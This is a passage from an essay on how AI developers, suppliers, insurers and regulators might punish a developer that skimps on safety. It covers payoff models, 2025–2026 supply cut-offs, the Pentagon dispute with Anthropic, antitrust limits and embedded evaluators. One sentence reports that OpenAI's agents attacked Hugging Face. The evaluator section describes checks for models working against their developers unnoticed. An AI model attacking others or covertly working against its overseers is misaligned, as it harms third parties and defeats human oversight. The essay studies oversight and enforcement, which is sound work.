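Developers depend on many such companies, including each other. Anthropic's models compete with SpaceX's, yet Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing power, according to a TechCrunch report cited in Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. Anthropic also supplies its Claude models to Cursor, a coding tool that SpaceX owns. Either company could hurt the other by refusing to deal with it, but would lose a lot of business itself.

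### Who can withhold what

How much a refusal hurts depends largely on how quickly the offender can replace what it has lost. The judgements in the table are rough because most of the relevant contracts are private.

| Who refuses | What they withhold | Loss to the offender | Loss to the refuser | Time to find a substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival developers | Models that the offender builds into its products | Large if customers choose the product for those models | Sales, though the refuser's own product may gain | Days or weeks if another developer has a similar model |
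| Rival developers | Safety research and warnings about threats | Small, though outsiders may lose a lot | Research and warnings from the offender in return | Long if only rivals have the information |
| Cloud and chip suppliers | Computing power | Very large | Very large, unless other buyers are waiting | Months or more when capacity is scarce |
| Large customers | Orders | Depends on their share of revenue | The cost of switching to another product | Depends on how many other buyers there are |
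| Investors | New capital | Large for a developer that spends more than it earns | Possible profits | Short while other investors are eager |
| Insurers | Cover against claims | Small, unless the developer must have cover | Premiums, less the claims avoided | Short if other insurers judge the risk differently |

Suppliers of computing power probably have the most leverage over a developer, because it can't train or run its models without them. But they could lose a lot of income by cutting it off. Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026) reports that Reflection, a start-up that builds open-source models, agreed to pay SpaceX's AI business $150 million a month from July 2026 through 2029, or $6.3 billion if the deal runs its full term. After the first three months, either company can end the deal with 90 days' notice, so SpaceX could drop Reflection over a safety breach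 without having to prove one.

The firms with the most power to refuse to deal with a developer don't necessarily have the best judgement about safety. SpaceX's AI business, for example, is the former xAI, which received a failing grade in the July 2026 safety index.

Investors can withhold only new money. When a shareholder sells, someone else buys the shares and the developer keeps the cash it raised. A falling share price makes later fundraising and staff pay more expensive, but one seller rarely moves the price much. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed on the stock market in November 2026, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. A fund that had planned to invest $800 million could have withheld only about 1% of that, and other investors would probably have bought the shares instead.

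Unlike most suppliers, an insurer can save money by turning away a developer that skips tests, because that developer is more likely to cause expensive claims. This makes an insurer's threat to refuse cover or charge more easier to believe than a threat to give up a good customer. But a rich developer can go without insurance unless a law, a lender or a customer requires it.

### How fast a substitute has to be

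In the one-round example, developer A gains 2 if it alone skimps on safety. Suppose that B's refusal to supply A lowers A's payoff by 3 for each full round that A goes without the supply, and lowers B's by 0.5. If A finds a perfect substitute partway through the round, it loses only part of the 3. The refusal therefore deters A only if A expects the search to take more than two-thirds of a round, which is six months if a round lasts nine.

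The refuser may also be a supplier, C, that isn't in the race. C gives up 0.5 by refusing and gets none of the benefit that B gets when A returns to restraint. Even if the refusal prevented the whole harm of 4 to outsiders, C would gain overall only if more than an eighth of that harm would otherwise have fallen on it. That is an implausibly large share for one company, so C would need another reason to refuse, such as pressure from staff or customers.

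Often the offender finds a substitute that is worse but good enough. Suppose the refusal costs A 3 in the first round and only 1 in every later round. If A keeps skimping while B restrains and keeps refusing, A gets 2 in the first round and 4 in each round after that. This beats permanent restraint when

2 + 4δ/(1 − δ) > 3/(1 − δ), and therefore δ > 1/2.

A patient developer would therefore accept one bad round to skimp on safety permanently. Patience makes this refusal less effective because the worst loss comes first, unlike with a grim trigger, which patience makes more effective because the losses come later. B would keep losing 0.5 a round to impose a penalty that no longer deters anyone.

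### Three refusals between AI companies

In June 2025, Anthropic cut off most of the Claude models it had been supplying directly to Windsurf, which makes a coding assistant. Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, said his company got less than five days' notice, according to DevX's *Anthropic cuts Windsurf’s access to Claude*. Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan's main reason was that OpenAI was reportedly buying Windsurf, and he thought it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025). He also said that Anthropic was short of computing power and wanted to save it for lasting partnerships.

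Windsurf had partial substitutes almost immediately. Neowin's *Anthropic cuts off Windsurf's Claude 3.x access* reported that it offered Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at a 25% discount. Windsurf also let users connect to Claude through their own accounts, but those on its free and trial plans lost direct access to the affected models. The American Bazaar reports that Windsurf also hadn't received direct access to the newer Claude 4 models at launch, while competing tools such as Cursor and GitHub Copilot apparently had. Lacking the new models when its competitors had them may have hurt Windsurf more than losing the old ones, because its product sells access to the latest models.

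Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude on 1 August 2025, after discovering that OpenAI's engineers had been using Anthropic's coding tool ahead of the launch of GPT-5. *Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025) reports that Anthropic called this a breach of its terms of service. OpenAI replied that testing competitors' models was "industry standard" and complained that Anthropic could still use OpenAI's models. OpenAI had its own models to work with, so it mainly lost a convenient way to compare them with Claude.

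The third case lasted longer. SpaceX bought Cursor for $60 billion in August 2026, and on 28 August OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying Cursor with models on 12 November. Until then, Cursor would get no new models, including Astra. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) explains that the contract gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a change of owner. OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would follow its terms, because Twitter, under Elon Musk's ownership, had broken a contract with OpenAI, and Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms.

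Within hours, Anthropic said it would provide more computing power for Claude in Cursor, according to *OpenAI to cut off AI models for SpaceX-owned Cursor* (Reuters, in The Star, 2026). Cursor's users could also keep using OpenAI's existing models through their own accounts. OpenAI acknowledged that the developers who used its models in Cursor would be most affected. They had done nothing wrong, so OpenAI gave the longest notice its contract allowed, 76 days. Long notice spares users some disruption, but it also gives the offender more time to find a replacement.

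OpenAI never carried out the cut-off. It extended Cursor's access on 12 November, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement that opened Astra to Cursor, by then renamed Grok Build. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that the agreement includes stronger protections on the use of OpenAI's models and their outputs. If those protections are substantial, the threat worked. But neither company has published the details, and Clubic relays other guesses from TechCrunch, including that OpenAI wanted the revenue before its own stock market listing, which would mean it dropped the threat for the income.

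In all three cases the refuser cited competition, scarce computing power or broken contract terms. OpenAI came closest to citing safety when it said that new capabilities made it more accountable for how partners used Astra. But it was worried about what SpaceX would do with OpenAI's models, and didn't object to how SpaceX tested its own. OpenAI didn't mention that SpaceX's AI business had released Grok 4.5 without a model card seven weeks earlier, which would have been an obvious example of a safety failing.

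The companies that refused also stood to gain. IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) predicted that the decision would strengthen Codex, OpenAI's own coding tool. That benefit made the threat more credible, but people would have had more reason to doubt the companies' motives if they had cited safety as their reason.

### How the Pentagon punished a safeguard

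The most serious refusal of 2026 targeted Anthropic, a developer that had kept its safeguards. The US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, was using Claude under a policy that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two because it didn't believe Claude was safe for either purpose.

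According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic on 24 February 2026 that it had until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise he would designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the department, anyone affiliated with the department, or any other agency. He also mentioned the alternative of declaring Anthropic essential to national security and forcing it to supply Claude without the limits.

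This threat included a demand, a deadline and a stated penalty, which made it much clearer than any the AI companies had made. Anthropic refused anyway. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military.

A large customer has far more power over a developer if it can make other customers refuse to buy as well. Losing the department's own orders would have been a small penalty for Anthropic. Their agreement was worth up to $200 million over two years, and $100 million a year is about one day of the company's revenue at its 2026 rate. The ban on contractors was the greater threat, because many of them were also Anthropic's customers. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department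 of War*, Anthropic gave the court evidence of possible cancellations worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars.

The department had used two laws to designate Anthropic, so Anthropic sued in two courts. On 27 August the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it. The judge agreed that the department could choose any supplier it liked, but found the broader measures "illegal and baseless". She noted that officials had threatened to treat Anthropic as essential to national security only days before they declared it a risk.

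On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law, two to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that this law defines a supply chain risk more broadly than the first, and that the majority held a supplier could be a risk without hostile intent. The majority also found that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's public advocacy on AI safety. The dissenting judge thought that this law, like the first, required malicious intent, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

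On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026) expects the court to agree, because in three major cases since 2018 it has reversed panels that sided with the executive (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). For now, an injunction blocks the wider ban, but the department can keep Anthropic out of its own contracts and subcontracts.

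In the department's defense, Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that a military can't plan properly if a supplier reserves control over lawful uses of a critical system. According to WFMD, a Pentagon spokesman said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. If so, the two limits would have restricted it little in practice, and the dispute was mostly about who gets to decide which uses are allowed.

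Whatever the motive, Anthropic lost business because it kept a safeguard. Suppose a customer takes 1 from developer A in each round that A shows restraint. Restraint is then worth 2 to A instead of 3, while skimping alone is still worth 5, so A's gain from skimping rises from 2 to 3. A refusal that takes 3 from a skimper would no longer deter A, because it would only cancel the gain. A punishment for corner-cutting may therefore also have to outweigh the business that a developer would lose by showing restraint.

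The penalty hasn't made Anthropic give up the two limits. The department required Anthropic to keep providing Claude for up to six months, which suggests that it couldn't replace the models quickly, even though Hegseth had said it had many other suppliers. The effect on other developers may be larger. The California judge found that officials wanted to make a public example of Anthropic, and a smaller company might well decide that taking the same stand was too risky.

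### Safety information and home-made supplies

When Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude, it said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety evaluations, according to The American Bazaar. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Yanks OpenAI’s Access to Claude Model* reported that OpenAI had been using Claude partly to see how it responded to prompts about self-harm and defamation. A complete cut-off would therefore have ended some safety comparisons. The Montreal Protocol had a similar exception for recycling equipment.

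Withholding safety information is a poor penalty. Suppose B knows about a new way of attacking AI models, and a warning would reduce the chance of a disaster with A's model from 10% to 5%. If B keeps quiet, the risk stays at 10%, and outsiders lose much more than A because most of the harm would fall on them. B may have good reason to hold back research that would also make A's models more capable, or details that A might leak, but it should still give A a basic warning, however badly A has behaved.

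A refusal can also push a developer to make what it used to buy. Fortune (2026) reports that SpaceX said in June 2026 it had been training a model with Cursor for a few months. OpenAI's notice came later, so it can't have prompted that project, but it gave SpaceX another reason to finish it. Once Cursor has a good enough model of its own, a second threat from OpenAI will have less effect. A supplier can usually make this threat only a few times before the customer prepares for it.

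### When a refusal is likely to work

Refusing to supply an offender is most likely to work when the offender needs the supply every day, can't replace it before benefiting from its head start, and can't easily build its own. Computing power meets these conditions better than access to a model does, at least while data centres are full and several developers sell comparable models. A cloud supplier with other buyers waiting would also lose little by turning one away.

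A company that wants to cut off an unsafe developer needs a contract that lets it act in time. OpenAI could cancel only because Cursor had changed owners, and might have had no such right if SpaceX had merely skipped a safety test. A supplier could add that right in advance. For example, it could include a term under which a developer that releases a model without the legally required safety results gets no new models or extra computing capacity until it publishes them. The developer would know what to avoid and how to get its supply back, and its existing users could keep working. The supplier would also find it harder to use the term as an excuse to hurt a competitor, because anyone can check whether the results are public.

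Even a well-written term won't do much if another company supplies what was withheld, as Anthropic offered to do for Cursor. When several suppliers sell much the same thing, if one refuses a customer, the business mostly moves to the others.

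## Getting several parties to punish together

Suppliers hurt a careless developer far more if they all refuse to deal with it. But each would rather leave the punishment to others, and so would rivals, investors and anyone else able to impose it.

Suppose that five developers would each gain 1 if someone punished an offender, but whoever did the punishing would lose 2. A developer that punished alone would end up with −1, so none of the five does it, and together they miss a joint gain of 5. Economists call this second-order free-riding, which means leaving the punishing to others while benefiting from the restraint it produces.

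Splitting the cost would leave each developer with a net gain of 0.6. But if each share is a separate act, such as refusing to supply the offender, and the penalty works only if all five act, a developer that acts loses 0.4 if anyone else holds back. Acting is worthwhile only if it thinks the chance that all four others will act is above 40%, which means being about 80% sure of each of them.

A penalty that needs only four of the five developers can survive one refusal, but it's harder to organise than one that needs all five. Each of the four loses 0.5, so everyone would rather be the fifth, who loses nothing. A developer's own effort matters only if exactly three of the other four act. If each acts independently with the same probability, the chance of that is at most 42%, below the 50% needed to justify giving up 0.5 to gain 1. So nobody acts unless the developers agree beforehand who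 will, and competition law limits what competitors may agree.

### Punishment in the laboratory

People punish more often than this reasoning predicts. In *Altruistic Punishment in Humans* (2002), Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter had 240 students play a game in groups of four. Each player received 20 units of money and could put any amount into a common project, which paid every member 0.4 units for each unit contributed. If all four contributed everything, each ended with 32 units, but a player who kept everything while the other three contributed everything ended with 44.

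The students played six rounds of this game, and six more in which they could also pay to punish each other after seeing everyone's contributions. Each unit a player spent took 3 from the target. Nobody met the same person twice, so a punisher couldn't profit if the target behaved better later. More than four in five players punished someone anyway, and most penalties went from above-average contributors to below-average ones.

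In the last round without penalties, about three-quarters of the players contributed 5 units or less, but in the last round with them, more than three-quarters contributed 15 or more. Three full contributors could together spend 5 units to take 15 from a free-rider, more than the 12 that the free-rider had gained.

Fehr and Gächter attribute the punishment in their experiment to anger at free-riders. An angry researcher may give up shares in protest at an employer, as Jacob Coxon did when he left Anthropic. Managers have to justify such a loss to a board, so the experiment is a better guide to what staff and critics might do than to what companies might.

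Anna Dreber, David Rand and colleagues found in *Winners Don't Punish* (2008) that punishing can be a bad strategy for the punisher. They had 104 people play a repeated game in pairs, with a three-in-four chance of another round after each one. A player could cooperate, by paying 1 to give the other player 2 or 3, or defect, by taking 1 from the other. In some versions a player could also punish, by paying 1 to make the other lose 4. The option to punish raised cooperation but not average earnings, and the people who punished most tended to earn least.

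Some of that may have been bad luck, since a player who met more defectors had more reason to punish. But the best earners usually answered defection by defecting too, which left them 2 better off in that round than punishing would have. Defecting in response is the laboratory equivalent of racing back, except that it harmed no one outside the pair. The result therefore confirms that racing back is tempting, but it would be no safer for AI developers.

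Penalties can also fall on people who cooperate. Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Gächter ran a similar contribution game in 16 cities for *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (2008). In some cities, players often punished the most generous contributors, and penalties then did little to increase cooperation. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic had a similar effect, since the company lost business for keeping a safeguard.

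### How nuclear operators policed each other

Companies have sometimes solved the problem by paying for enforcement before anyone breaks a rule. US nuclear operators did this through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), an inspection body they set up after the Three Mile Island accident. Joseph Rees's history of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), takes its title from the operators' fear that another serious accident at any plant could turn the public and the government against all of them.

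INPO inspects each plant with teams that include experienced people from other operators. The teams rate the plant from 1 (best) to 5. INPO didn't publish the ratings, but it showed them to the industry's chief executives at their annual meeting, so an executive with a poorly rated plant had to face colleagues who knew about it. The industry's insurer also used the ratings when setting premiums.

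All the operators paid dues to INPO, so none had to decide after an offence whether to pay for inspecting and confronting the offender. The insurer had a financial reason to charge riskier plants more. If an operator ignored both INPO and the insurer, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, could fine it or close the plant.

Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant owned by the Philadelphia Electric Company, showed the limits of peer pressure. By Rees's account, INPO had pressed the company for years to run the plant better, with little success. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that control room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO judged the company's recovery plan inadequate.

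In January 1988 INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote to the company's chief executive that its problems went well beyond the control room and included how senior managers ran its nuclear business. He made sure the board knew INPO's view. Within months, the company's president resigned and its chief executive retired. The plant began to restart in 1989.

INPO achieved something a regulator would have found hard, because experts from the same industry told a company's board that its top managers were the problem. But they did so nine months after the NRC had closed the plant, when the company was losing money every day and needed the NRC's permission to reopen. INPO's earlier criticism, without the pressure of a closure, hadn't been enough.

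### A programme without penalties

The US chemical industry's trade association started Responsible Care in the late 1980s, after a leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members promised to follow codes on matters such as pollution and accident prevention. In the programme's early years, no outsider checked whether members kept this promise, and the association had no explicit penalties for breaking it.

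Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme's results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), using data on toxic emissions from thousands of US plants between 1987 and 1996. They found that companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to be members, and that members improved more slowly than non-members. They suggest that companies could benefit from the programme's good name without doing the work.

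The companies hadn't joined at random, so members might have improved slowly for reasons unrelated to the programme. But the study doesn't support the hope that a shared code will work through goodwill alone. Besides the link to a regulator that Askell and colleagues stressed, INPO probably benefited from the insurer, the inspections and the operators' local monopolies.

| Condition | US nuclear operators in the 1980s | AI developers in late 2026 |
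|---|---|---|
| One company's accident hurts the others | Yes | Partly, since rivals may also win its customers |
| The companies hardly compete for customers | Yes, most had local monopolies | No |
| Nearly everyone takes part | Yes | No, Chinese developers are outside the US schemes |
| Inspectors can see inside | Yes | At Anthropic and, within limits, at OpenAI |
| Inspectors apply an agreed standard | Yes | Not yet |
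| An insurer charges more for poor ratings | Yes | No comparable industry-wide insurer |
| A regulator can shut an offender down | Yes | Not in the US without going to court |

AI developers share some of the nuclear operators' fear of one another's accidents. In November 2026, for example, nonprofits sued five AI companies even though only OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. But a nuclear operator could share its best methods with a struggling plant in another state without losing customers, while an AI developer that shares its best methods with a struggling developer helps a competitor.

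### What competition law forbids

Nuclear operators could discipline each other with little risk of a price-fixing case. AI developers face more risk under Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the US law against agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Two Supreme Court rulings show why an agreement to punish a developer that cuts corners on safety could violate that law.

The first is *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941). The Guild's members designed and made expensive dresses, which other manufacturers copied. The designs had no legal protection, so the members agreed not to sell to shops that stocked copies. About 12,000 retailers agreed to cooperate, many only because they feared losing their supply. The Guild inspected the shops, audited its members' books and fined members who broke the boycott.

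The Guild had solved second-order free-riding by punishing anyone who failed to punish. The Court held the scheme unlawful and objected to a private group acting as lawmaker, court and enforcer. It added that the boycott would have been unlawful even if every state had banned the copying. By that reasoning, developers couldn't defend a boycott of a rival just by showing that the rival had broken a safety law.

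The second ruling, *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), dealt with safety directly. The society's code of ethics barred engineers from competing on price. The society argued that clients would otherwise pick the cheapest engineer, who would skimp on the design and endanger the public. This is close to the argument for restraint between AI developers. The Court refused to consider the society's argument, saying that exceptions for dangerous goods and services would be "tantamount to a repeal of the statute". In its view, only Congress could decide that competition was too dangerous.

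Later courts have been less strict about boycotts. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), the Supreme Court said a group's decision to expel a member isn't automatically unlawful unless the group has market power or controls something competitors need. A small association of safety-minded start-ups might therefore be able to expel a careless member. The leading developers and their chip suppliers would find it much harder to show they lack such power.

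Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a court could treat a joint slowdown as a restriction on output, a category judges condemn without weighing the benefits. The firm's lawyers think a deal to invest in safety research together, with each company choosing its own timetable, would look very different to a court.

The potential cost is high because a company that wins a private antitrust case can recover three times its losses. Suppose the five developers agree to impose a penalty of 3 on A, and A sues. If A won, they would owe 9, or 1.8 each if split equally. Each had gained 0.6 from punishing together, so a one-in-three chance of losing would cancel the gain, even before legal fees.

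### What developers can still do

A developer can still decide on its own to refuse a customer, slow down or publish the standard it expects of its partners. According to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, companies can also share technical warnings, such as details of a new attack or a weakness in a model. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said that properly designed sharing of cybersecurity warnings was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Talks about release dates, training budgets or the pace of progress are much riskier.

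Developers may also jointly ask the government to act, even against a competitor. Since *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr*, a 1961 case about railway companies' lobbying, US courts have generally protected such joint petitions unless they are shams. Five developers that couldn't lawfully agree to boycott A could therefore sign one letter asking a regulator to investigate it. They would split the lawyers' bill equally, and the regulator would bear most of the cost of punishing A.

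A group whose plan might violate antitrust law can describe it to the Justice Department and ask whether the department intends to challenge it. A favorable answer offers some reassurance, but a state or a private company can still sue. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) mentions a new lawsuit accusing leading AI developers of coordinating to slow progress.

There is also little general guidance. According to aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel*, the government withdrew its guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. Officials asked for comments on a replacement in early 2026 but had not issued one by July.

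### The search for an exemption

Amodei's September essay asked for a "narrow waiver" to cover certain safety conversations. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported on 7 October that AI companies had since approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them slow development together.

The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had already said that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that seek regulation and an antitrust exemption at once, according to *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* in The Indian Express. He feared that the two together would protect established companies from challengers. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller developer Cohere, also objected to letting a few companies with shared commercial interests write the rules under an antitrust waiver.

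Others think an exemption is unnecessary. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argued that the law doesn't prohibit legitimate cooperation on safety. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said his company had been talking to Anthropic and Google DeepMind about safety for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver. An exemption is probably unnecessary for talks about threats and testing methods, but it doesn't follow that the three companies could lawfully agree to cut off a fourth.

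Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, proposed something much narrower. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*, their bill would let AI companies share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to steal from them. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety* relayed a Bloomberg report that the bill had become part of the annual defence bill.

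It is unclear whether the antitrust exemption will become law. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, wrote on 17 September that senators had secured the exemption earlier in the year. But Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, write that lawmakers were still arguing at the start of December over the contents of the final defence bill.

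Even if the exemption becomes law, it would cover only sharing information. It could help developers learn that A had lost control of a model, but each would still have to decide separately how to respond.

### A finding that everyone can act on

Parties that decide separately can still punish together if they all learn the same thing at the same time. In the earlier example, the penalty works only if all five developers act. Suppose each has a 70% chance of finding A's breach convincing from its own evidence. A convinced developer then puts the chance that all four others are convinced at only 24%. It needs that chance to be more than 40% to act, so it holds back.

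Now suppose that an outside evaluator publishes its finding, which has a 90% chance of convincing all five developers. If each expects the others to act once convinced, acting is worth 0.9 − 0.4, or 0.5. Each developer now knows that the others have seen the same evidence, although punishing is no less burdensome than before.

A developer can be convinced that a rival should be punished and still do nothing, so it helps if parties say in advance how they will respond. A cloud company's contract might withhold extra capacity from a developer with missing safety results. An insurer might charge more after a bad safety report, and a large customer might require a clean one before buying. A regulator could open an inquiry. Each would follow its own rules for its own reasons, without any agreement between them.

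The evaluator has to be careful about what it adds to the finding. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema chain sent one letter to eight film distributors, naming all of them as recipients, and asked each to impose the same conditions on rival cinemas. The distributors went along, and the Supreme Court treated this as a conspiracy even without proof that they had spoken to each other. An evaluator that reports a missed test takes much less legal risk than one that urges every supplier to cut the developer off. It should also not tell one developer about another's release plans.

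A shared finding can also cause everyone to make the same mistake. If five developers judge A independently and each has a 10% chance of wrongly condemning it, the chance that all five do so is 1 in 100,000. That chance rises to 1 in 10 if they all rely on one evaluator with the same error rate. Having a second evaluator check the finding independently would lower it to 1 in 100 but cause some delay.

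The risk of error depends on what the evaluator is judging. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports researchers' doubts that tests can accurately predict how an AI system will behave in the real world. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, said it is very difficult to learn much from tests about settings other than the ones tested. People could argue for months over a finding that A's model is too dangerous. A finding that A promised a test and did not run it is a better trigger for a penalty because it would leave them less to argue about.

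### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators could rarely establish such facts before 2026, because they mostly saw finished models. On 12 September Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators employee-like access, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Neither company needed the other's agreement, so competition law was no obstacle. An evaluator inside the company can also detect violations sooner.

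Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic's first choice of embedded evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture, which Anthropic would pay directly and with which it already ran a joint business group. The choice raised doubts, and a group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

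Anthropic's later arrangement with six researchers from METR is much stronger. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, they have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. METR will publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can't block publication and can ask for removals only in narrow categories, such as customer data and details of model architecture. METR may tell readers what kind of material it removed and whether it thinks the removal was justified.

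On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with the evaluators METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo is sending a team of six for four months and will publish two reports. It will examine whether training has rewarded models for working against their developers, whether the models have tried to do so in internal use, and whether anyone would notice.

OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but can't demand a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so, which would at least show readers where information is missing.

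thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but concludes that the terms fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised. The post adds that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House accord and didn't mention his pledge. The agreements are for a first phase, so OpenAI could still widen the access later.

OpenAI's four evaluators each have their own focus, so they won't necessarily all check each finding. Apollo mostly examines how the models behave, so it might find a serious problem in a model that OpenAI had tested exactly as promised, or no problem in a model whose tests OpenAI had skipped. METR's remit at Anthropic includes the company's practices, so its findings are closer to what others could use against a developer that cuts corners.

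Anthropic compares its arrangement to bank supervision, in which examiners work permanently inside the largest banks. But bank examiners work for an authority that can punish the bank, and METR can only publish its findings. Anthropic also decides whether the evaluators stay. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) found no agreement on who should pay evaluators or whom they should report to.

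The developers could all pay into a common fund, as INPO's members pay dues, and an independent board could choose the evaluators. No single developer could then get rid of an evaluator by ending its contract. The developers would have to let competitors join on fair terms, or the fund could become the kind of private gatekeeper that worries competition officials.

### The letter and the accord

In September more than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which, according to Fudenberg and Koh, urges the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed for pacing. Those tools might eventually make breaches easier to detect. But the letter is a request to a government, so a developer that ignores it breaks no promise. Signing also demands much less of scientists than punishing a developer would, and those who signed haven't promised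 to refuse work at a careless company.

The White House accord of 29 September comes closer to a common rule. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business signed it, and that it creates no new legal duties. Each company agreed to monitor its models, set up an internal team to check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee it all.

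Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains that, under the accord, each company's internal team and board committee must make sure the company fixes any faults they learn about. The companies have no common auditor or testing method, though they are to meet regularly to develop standards. The accord has no penalties, and the other five companies have no duty to respond if one ignores its auditor. In this respect it resembles the early Responsible Care programme more than INPO, although the outside auditors are an improvement.

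The companies took a small step towards a checkable promise on 3 December, when they met the administration's AI task force. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that they agreed to form the internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026. They committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027 and will "aim" to have their board committees review compliance by the same date.

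Congress might provide some of the missing enforcement. According to Lau and colleagues, Representative Lori Trahan was reworking her bill, the FRONTIER Act, in November. The revision would expand incident reporting and require audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. If such a bill passed, an evaluator's report could start a legal process, and the other developers wouldn't have to bear the harm of punishing the developer themselves.

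Until then, the December deadline is a modest test of whether the signatories will hold each other to their commitments. If one of them has no auditor by New Year's Day, the other five can criticise it publicly or reconsider their dealings with it, but each can also wait for another to act first.

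## Setting the size of the penalty and the terms for ending it

The White House accord doesn't specify what penalty a company should face for breaking its promises, or how it could make amends. It would help to settle both in advance, because an offender is likely to dispute a penalty that its rivals invent afterwards.

### How large a penalty has to be

In the one-round example, developer A gains 2 each round it skimps while developer B restrains. Suppose A can skimp for three rounds before anyone notices, and others have a 60% chance of catching it after that. A gains 6, so the expected penalty, 0.6*P*, must be at least 6 to deter it. The penalty *P* must therefore be at least 10, which is more than A earns in three rounds of mutual restraint.

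The penalty has to be larger if A discounts future rounds. With a discount factor of 0.8, the three gains are worth 2 + 1.6 + 1.28, or 4.88, when A decides whether to skimp. A penalty in the fourth round counts for only 0.512 of its size, so it has to be at least 4.88/(0.6 × 0.512), or about 15.9.

Making A hand back its gain of 6 isn't enough, because with a 60% chance of being caught it could still expect to keep 2.4. Lost sales may not be enough either. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models a developer caught skimping as earning nothing from its product in that round, because customers won't adopt it. With a 60% chance of being caught immediately, A would expect 2 if it alone skimped, less than the 3 it gets from restraint. But if the breach can come to light only in the third round, A's expected loss is 0.6 × 5, or 3, which is less than the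 6 it has gained.

Once A has started skimping on safety, a flat penalty of 10 also gives it little reason to stop, unless a longer breach is more likely to be discovered. A penalty of 3.3 for each round of skimping adds up to about the same amount after three rounds, but A can reduce the total by stopping earlier.

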